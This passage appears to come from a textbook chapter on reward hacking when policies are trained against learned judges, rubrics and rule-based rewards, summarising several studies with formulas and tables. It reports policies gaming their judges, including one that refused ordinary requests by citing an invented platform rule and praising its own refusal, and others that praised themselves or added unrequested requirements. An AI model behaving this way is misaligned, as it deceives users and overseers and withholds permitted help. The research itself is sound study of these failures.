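Reinforcement learning compounds the effect. If GRPO samples replies in groups of eight, about a third of the groups at the start include a reply with a timetable. That reply gets the largest advantage in its group, so the update makes timetables more likely, and they appear in more than 5% of the next batch. A check before training would have shown that the judge was 95% accurate on the policy's replies, but after enough steps it could be wrong about most of them.

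### The proxy score and the gold score

To observe this in a real training run, researchers need a second score that they trust more than the judge's. Collecting enough human ratings is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

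The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence that the KL penalty uses. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

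for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain runs out at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues fitted it on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

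Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies trained against them could move further from their starting point before the gold score began to fall. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this work did not produce an explicit law for the effect of data quantity. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point.

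The KL penalty, which developers add partly to prevent this problem, did not raise the curve. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no judge in the training loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

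Random noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting a response with a higher proxy score still raises its expected quality. The share of the proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter as much variance as the quality, 80% of the gain is real, however hard the developer optimises, so something else must make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the proxy's training data. The proxy then scores length highly, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. The researchers had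 seen this happen in other experiments with the same setup.

They also note that a policy might actively manipulate its judge. They thought their GPT-3-series models were too weak to do this, but warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models.

### Checking the judge against correct answers

A gold reward model is still a network, so a sceptic could say that the two scores diverged because the gold model was wrong. Mathematics offers a better check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on the GSM8K word problems against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang then checked the policies' answers to 200 new problems against the key. The results for the smaller policy, with half a billion parameters, include these:

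| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Answers that are correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The two weakest judges ended up accepting nearly every answer from a policy that got almost none right. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the same policy finished at 32% accuracy. This small policy learned little from the key, but its accuracy did not collapse. A policy three times the size gained 5.4 percentage points from the key and no detectable amount from any judge.

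Some of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Within a family of models, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training, but even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of them late in the run. Wang tested only 12 pairings of policy and judge, using models that are small by current standards.

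### Which mistake does the policy find?

A judge has many weaknesses, and a policy can only exploit those it comes across. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Some were easy to satisfy, and one accepted a single opening brace as a response on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" alone on 61%.

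Lyu and colleagues proposed that a policy first exploits the weakness with the highest exposure. They define exposure as the rate at which the untrained policy produces a pattern, multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. In a run with 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it.

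The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and it was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

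Every case of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved, because GRPO gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are rewarded. If one response in a group of eight is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if six are, each gets only +0.58. On a hard problem, the fake answer is often the only one rewarded, so the update reinforces it strongly.

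The researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce the study's 14 patterns more often, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy matched any of them. Policies without this fine-tuning did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. In short runs, a policy is therefore likely to find only exploits that resemble what it already writes. Refusals are an obvious candidate because chat models write them regularly.

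### Training against judges that reason

Developers have hoped that judges that reason before giving a mark would be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with an updated version of the proxy-and-gold design. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, marked responses from a range of models on a scale of 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these marks to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

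Some of these judges gave a mark immediately. The others wrote out their reasoning first, and they learned in two stages. They began by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks (distillation), and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's mark and $s$ the gold judge's. A judge that gives 5 when the gold judge gave 7 receives 0.95, and an invalid mark receives −1. The learned judges thus had a simple rule to check their own answers during training, even though the policies they went on to grade did not.

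Liu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against the finished judges. Each run lasted up to 1,200 steps on a broad mix of ordinary requests. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the maximum mark of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's marks rose and then dropped steeply. A larger judge delayed the drop and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the drop. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

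With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again approached the maximum score from their own judge. This time the gold judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so the reasoning judges had worked by the researchers' own standard.

### A refusal that earned top marks

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse requests. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that help a person succeed, it declined, falsely claimed that the platform's rules prohibited such writing, and added a passage approving of the refusal. All 100 responses that the researchers read used this approach.

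This exploit combines over-refusal (declining requests that are safe to answer) with prompt injection (including material in a text to influence the model that reads it). The gold judge gave the essay a 9. Its reasoning repeated the invented rule as fact, concluded that a refusal was correct and found nothing adversarial, even though its instructions were to mark any response written to manipulate the score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

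The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the harder, more technical prompts it scored only 39.1%, slightly above the 38.2% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. The other two policies did not do as well on this benchmark, so the exploit's success depends partly on the model that learns it.

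Models can also exploit a judge without refusing. In a smaller experiment, a judge compared pairs of responses instead of marking them one by one, and each response's reward was the share of the others in its group that it beat. The Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. It achieved these scores partly by adding requirements the user had never made and then meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and penalise the competing response for ignoring them.

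The main comparison therefore does not show that reasoning judges produce better policies. The gold judge's falling scores did reveal problems in the policies trained with non-reasoning judges, but it gave its highest scores to responses that no user would want. The researchers discovered this by reading the responses. An automated pipeline that relied on the gold judge or on Arena-Hard would have recorded a success. The slow improvement before the jump may have been real, but the only measure of it comes from the same judge.

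### Why agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge's marks matched the gold judge's on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which on their scale is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The next table shows each judge's alpha and the gold judge's marks for the policies trained with that judge.

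| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Mixed, and lower on average than with full effort |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |
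| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Fell more severely than with medium effort |

The judge with the best agreement score was exploited by the policies in the usual way. It used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the gold judge had written for each request. The rubrics raised its agreement by about two points but did not protect it in training. Two judges near the middle of the table, with scores of 85.99 and 85.94, led to opposite results.

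The test examples probably explain this. They came from the same collection of responses as the judges' training data, so few, if any, would have contained a refusal based on an invented rule. A high score therefore showed that the judge was accurate on the kind of responses the policy wrote at the start of training, but it was weak evidence of accuracy on the responses the policy would write a thousand steps later. The mathematical judges that Lyu and colleagues studied had the same weakness, since their accuracy on ordinary answers did not show how they would treat a lone brace.

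Distillation and reasoning effort mattered more. When the researchers skipped distillation and trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, the policies' gold marks collapsed. They also compared judges trained at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a mark. Only the policies trained with the high-effort judge earned consistently strong gold marks. Using an ordinary Qwen3-4B model as the judge, with reasoning but no fine-tuning on the gold judge's marks, improved the policies very little.

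Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that such detailed supervision may be critical. A less encouraging explanation also fits the ablations. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, has probably learned its blind spots too, including a tendency to accept responses that cite a rule. A policy trained against such a judge would find exploits that also work on gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained without distillation has different blind spots, so exploits that work on it get low scores from the gold judge. Under this explanation, closer imitation left the reward hacking in place but made the gold judge unable to detect it. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. That would require careful human ratings or another measure of quality that does not share the gold judge's weaknesses. The success against GPT-4.1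 suggests that models from different training runs share some of these weaknesses.

### An exploit that looks like caution

Many exploits are easy to spot once someone reads the output, such as a lone brace submitted as a solution or answers that keep getting longer. A refusal that cites a rule is harder to recognise as an exploit, because developers want to see such refusals when a request is dangerous. In a safety run, a rising refusal rate might look like progress. Whether a refusal is right depends on the request and the developer's actual rules, and a judge without a copy of those rules cannot distinguish a real rule from an invented one.

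Models commonly apologise when they decline unsafe requests, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together in the data. A judge may therefore learn to favour outward signs of refusal, such as apologies. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models as safety evaluators by adding a fixed apology, among other things, to the responses being compared, and concluded that these evaluators are not robust to such changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which it presents as a case of overoptimisation.

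A refusal of this sort would harm the traveller. Suppose the policy replies that its rules forbid any discussion of medication and that declining is the responsible choice. The reply contains no dangerous instructions, and the judge may give it a high mark, but it leaves out the warning the traveller needs. The same policy might choose B in the four-option question. The verifier and the judge would then both report success on a case that the model handles badly.

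A policy can also learn to refuse because its judge is too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, so the researchers raised the confidence required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, one judge had to be more than 98% confident. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because its confidence was only 96%.

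Of the 750 training questions, the Llama model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known. It still knew the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had been refusing. In another test, they used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key would, and set its verdicts on the twelve training answers by hand. The model refused 5% of the unseen questions when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

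The usual summary figures did not show the loss. Models trained with equally strict but random rejections declined about as many questions they could answer overall, but those questions were of many kinds. A majority vote of five judges did not help either, because the judges shared the same doubt and together rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The policy learns that answering a certain kind of question is rarely rewarded and that declining is safer, which does not require it to manipulate anyone.

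A safety judge that tends to reject answers to questions about medication could plausibly have the same effect, teaching a policy to refuse travellers who only need to be told to call their doctor. Some developers try to counter this with a separate judge that penalises refusals of harmless requests, as in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). It is still unknown whether the pattern Yue and Vance found carries over to free text. They tested this once with a refusal task, but the result was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

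## Can written rules and rubrics make open-ended feedback reliable?

A judge that gives a reply one overall mark has to weigh accuracy, safety, tone and length together, and a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes on any of them. Developers have therefore tried to make grading free text more like checking a multiple-choice answer, by listing what a good reply should contain and having a model or script check each item separately. OpenAI and others have done this in safety training, but most of the work on rubrics comes from general post-training on medical and scientific questions.

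### Turning a safety policy into small questions

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the idea from OpenAI, started from a weakness of human feedback. Labellers without precise instructions fall back on their own habits. In one experiment, some labellers favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting a habit like this often means collecting new labels.

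The researchers instead began with a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigned each kind of request one of three responses. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says it cannot help. In a soft refusal, it also declines but acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous.

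They then broke the policy down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. The request determines which propositions count in a reply's favour. For example, a reply should include a statement of inability to help if the user wants malware, but not if the user wants a historical summary.

A language model reads the request, the reply and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no to each proposition. Mu and colleagues tuned the grading prompts on 518 replies that they had labelled by hand. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the next largest judged 74.8% correctly. The method is "rule based" in that people write the rules, but a learned judge still decides whether a reply satisfies them.

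The probability that the grader assigns to "yes" on proposition $i$ becomes a number $q_i$. Related propositions also combine into broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content", which enter the reward in the same way. A weighted sum of these numbers is added to the score of a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,q_i(x,y)$$

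To choose the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the forbidden content. Whenever the policy document ranks reply $y_a$ above reply $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

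The loss is zero once the better reply's total score leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a 3 to the reply with a timetable for skipping the traveller's doses and a 2 to the careful reply. The propositions must then favour the careful reply by at least 2, which makes up the 1-point deficit and gives it a 1-point lead. Each type of response has only about twenty weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

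Members of the team compared the resulting model with two others, without knowing which model had written which reply.

| Training data or reward | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

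The rule-based model had the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, but the model trained on human labels was the safest of the three. By the team's automated measure, 4.0% of the rule-based model's replies to unsafe prompts from real conversations contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. A developer who worries more about dangerous content than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

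The human baseline also depended on how the team assembled the data. The first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained a second model, the one in the table. A better balanced set of labels might have narrowed the gap further.

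Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because a refusal of a harmless request loses reward as soon as the policy produces it, but this works only if the grader recognises harmless requests. When Mu and colleagues tried smaller graders, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal increased.

They also acknowledge that propositions suit behaviour that is explicit and easy to judge, and would suit the quality of an essay less well. The traveller's case falls between the two. A grader can easily detect whether a reply tells her to call the prescriber, but has to judge the whole text to decide whether it explains the danger accurately and well enough to change her mind.

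### From refusals to safe completions

A year later OpenAI moved back towards judging the whole text. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of training models to either answer or refuse a request. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one.

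Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, grades the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score the final reply between 0 and 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is their product:

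$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Suppose the careful reply to the traveller scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and the timetable scores 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.09. If the scores were added, a high enough helpfulness score could make up for a safety penalty, whereas multiplying them gives zero whenever the safety score is zero. Multiplying also gives a bare refusal a low reward without a separate rule against refusing.

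Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave safer replies to dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and was about as safe as the other version on openly malicious requests. Its safe replies were more helpful, and its failures were less severe. GPT-5 showed similar improvements over o3, but those models differ in many other ways.

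Multiplying the scores does not make either more reliable. The safety model has to decide whether a reply would give real help to someone planning harm, which is much harder than spotting an apology. If it missed the problem with the timetable and gave it a 1, the timetable would score 0.9, higher than the careful reply. A refusal that cites an invented rule, like the one that got the top score in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, might score well on both because it would look safe and well explained. Safe-completion training checks something closer to what the developer cares about, but it depends more on a learned judge.

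### A rule that rewards refusal

A developer who distrusts learned judges could have code look for refusals instead. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards of this kind to train Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, some harmless, some risky and some ambiguous. A script classed a reply as a refusal if it contained any of eleven phrases such as "I cannot", and the score depended on the item's label.

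| Item | Outcome-only: refuse | Outcome-only: answer | Answer-aware: refuse | Answer-aware: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Under the outcome-only reward, refusing an ambiguous item always scores 1.5 points more than answering it, regardless of the image or the quality of the answer. A penalty of 0.01 per word widens the difference for longer answers. With both the penalty and a 0.1 bonus for writing more than five words, a ten-word refusal earns 2.0 and a hundred-word answer earns −0.4. Yao and colleagues built in this imbalance to see how a policy would respond.

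The reward also encourages refusal on items with clear labels, because the policy sees the image and the question but not the label. Suppose an item has a probability $p$ of being risky and is otherwise harmless. The expected scores, before the length terms, are

$$\text{refuse: } 3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{answer: } -3p + 1.5(1-p) = 1.5 - 4.5p$$

Refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore refuse many items that are probably harmless.

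The answer-aware reward removes the bonus for refusing ambiguous items and adds a comparison with a reference answer:

$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + \text{length and repetition terms}$$

Here $b$ is the score from the table and $c$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. The reference for an ambiguous item is a normal answer with a brief safety note. A hundred-word answer that includes 36% of the reference's words gets 0.25 for answering and 1.8 for the shared words, or 1.15 in total after the length terms. A ten-word refusal that includes 4% of them gets −0.1 for refusing and 0.6 for the shared words, or 0.5 in total, so answering now scores higher than refusing.

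To measure the effect, a much larger model judged whether each reply was reward hacking. Under its instructions, hacking included needless refusals, stock refusals and generic replies that ignored the question. The next table gives the share of replies that counted as hacking when training and testing used only items with clear labels.

| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
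| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The answer-aware reward clearly helped, but these rates also include failures other than over-refusal, so we can't tell from them exactly how many needless refusals it prevented. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous items to training and testing, the rates for the smallest model rose to 48.1% and 30.6%.

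The +2.0 for refusing an ambiguous item cannot explain the 42.6%, because that run contained no ambiguous items. The one-third threshold probably explains some of it. The answer-aware scores in the table raise that threshold only to 0.36, so most of the improvement on clear items probably comes from the comparison with the reference answer.

Adding checks did not always reduce hacking. When the reward script also gave credit for naming objects in the image, hacking rose at every model size, from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest. A policy can name objects without using them to answer the question. When a model judged whether a reply's claims matched the image, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, but that test used questions about charts, so the two results are not directly comparable.

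### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Another remedy for over-refusal changes how the policy reasons before it answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* examined four open reasoning models and found that they rarely explored harmful readings of a request. When they did, they tended to give a harmful answer. The paper argues that a model must think through both the harmful and harmless readings of an ambiguous request to tell which applies.

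On harmful prompts, the training therefore rewards the reasoning and the answer for opposite things. A moderation model gives any text $t$ a harm score $M(t)$ between 0 and 1. The reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ then earn

$$r_{\mathrm{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big) \qquad\qquad r_{\mathrm{answer}} = 1 - M(y)$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any reward for reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the whole response receives a helpfulness score. GRPO computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response instead, the reasoning became more and more harmful and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

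The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 0.892 for training on the answer's safety alone. The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, so a score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both or 100% on one and about 85% on the other. The increase therefore does not show how far over-refusal fell. The training still relies on learned judges for both safety and helpfulness. It also deliberately puts harmful text into the model's reasoning, which a developer would not want users to read.

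### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric extends the idea of propositions to tasks where quality has many parts. A judge marks each criterion on the list separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge credits criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and all the weights $w_k$ are positive, then

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for the traveller might give 4 points for explaining the risk of clots, 4 for advising against stopping before speaking to the prescriber, and 2 for clear organisation. The timetable meets only the last criterion, so it should score 2 points out of 10, or 0.2. But its last line mentions doctors, and a judge that accepts this as advice not to stop will give it 0.6. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error verifier failure.

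They distinguish it from a limitation in the rubric's design. Suppose another reply meets all three criteria and then adds invented figures about how long the drug stays in the body. Even a perfect judge would give that reply 1.0, because no criterion covers invented figures.

To measure verifier failure, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong, much more expensive one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On replies written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

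Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures probably understate the errors, because a credit counts as an error only if all three panel members reject it.

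The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a reply that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it credited something the reply only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The timetable's last line could easily earn credit this way.

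The difference between the judges also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

The second problem occurred even with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared replies to medical questions from before and after training with that judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

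The contents of the rubrics may explain the losses. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 9% to correctness or to things it should avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training on rubrics with a different balance would prevent the losses.

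They ran each configuration only once, and the judges that worked without rubrics were language models too. However, such judges often favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter replies. Still, across the four main runs, the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones.

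A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They added the rubric to the policy's prompt, had it write ten replies, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it probably cannot reveal anything the rubric omits.

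### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding one known bias to the reward. A judge scored each reply against the rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a particular feature. They used four such features: certain words, a certain output format, a phrase of blessing, and praise for the reply itself.

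The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus made the two scores start to diverge and the feature became common among high-scoring replies.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions: start of hacking | Instructions: IFBench score | Medical: start of hacking | Medical: HealthBench score |
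|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Output format | Step 301 | 27.3 | No hacking | – |
| Phrase of blessing | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |

All six policies that exploited the bonus did worse on the benchmark for their own task than the policy trained without a bonus. Self-praise took the longest to appear, so a developer who checked for hacking only in the first few hundred steps would have missed it. It also did the most harm, leaving both models well below their starting scores.

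Wang and colleagues found that hacking started earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good replies. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction data, the ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. The medical data showed the same order, and higher ratios again went with earlier starts. A feature that often accompanies good work probably spreads at first because the rubric rewards the good work. The evidence is limited to six runs with one small model, but the pattern is a concern for safety training because apologies often accompany correct refusals.

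The researchers suspect that, in the two settings without hacking, the policy rarely produced the feature by chance. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits the mistakes it most often runs into. It also means a run without visible hacking does not show that the judge is unbiased.

### Leaving out criteria at random

If a policy exploits particular criteria, a developer can make those criteria a less dependable source of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They used the same remaining criteria to reward every reply to a prompt, so GRPO could still compare the replies fairly. The judge still graded the full rubric in a single call, so removing criteria required no extra judging.

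Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a separate gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' replies to separate benchmark questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter models' peak gold scores and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

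| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

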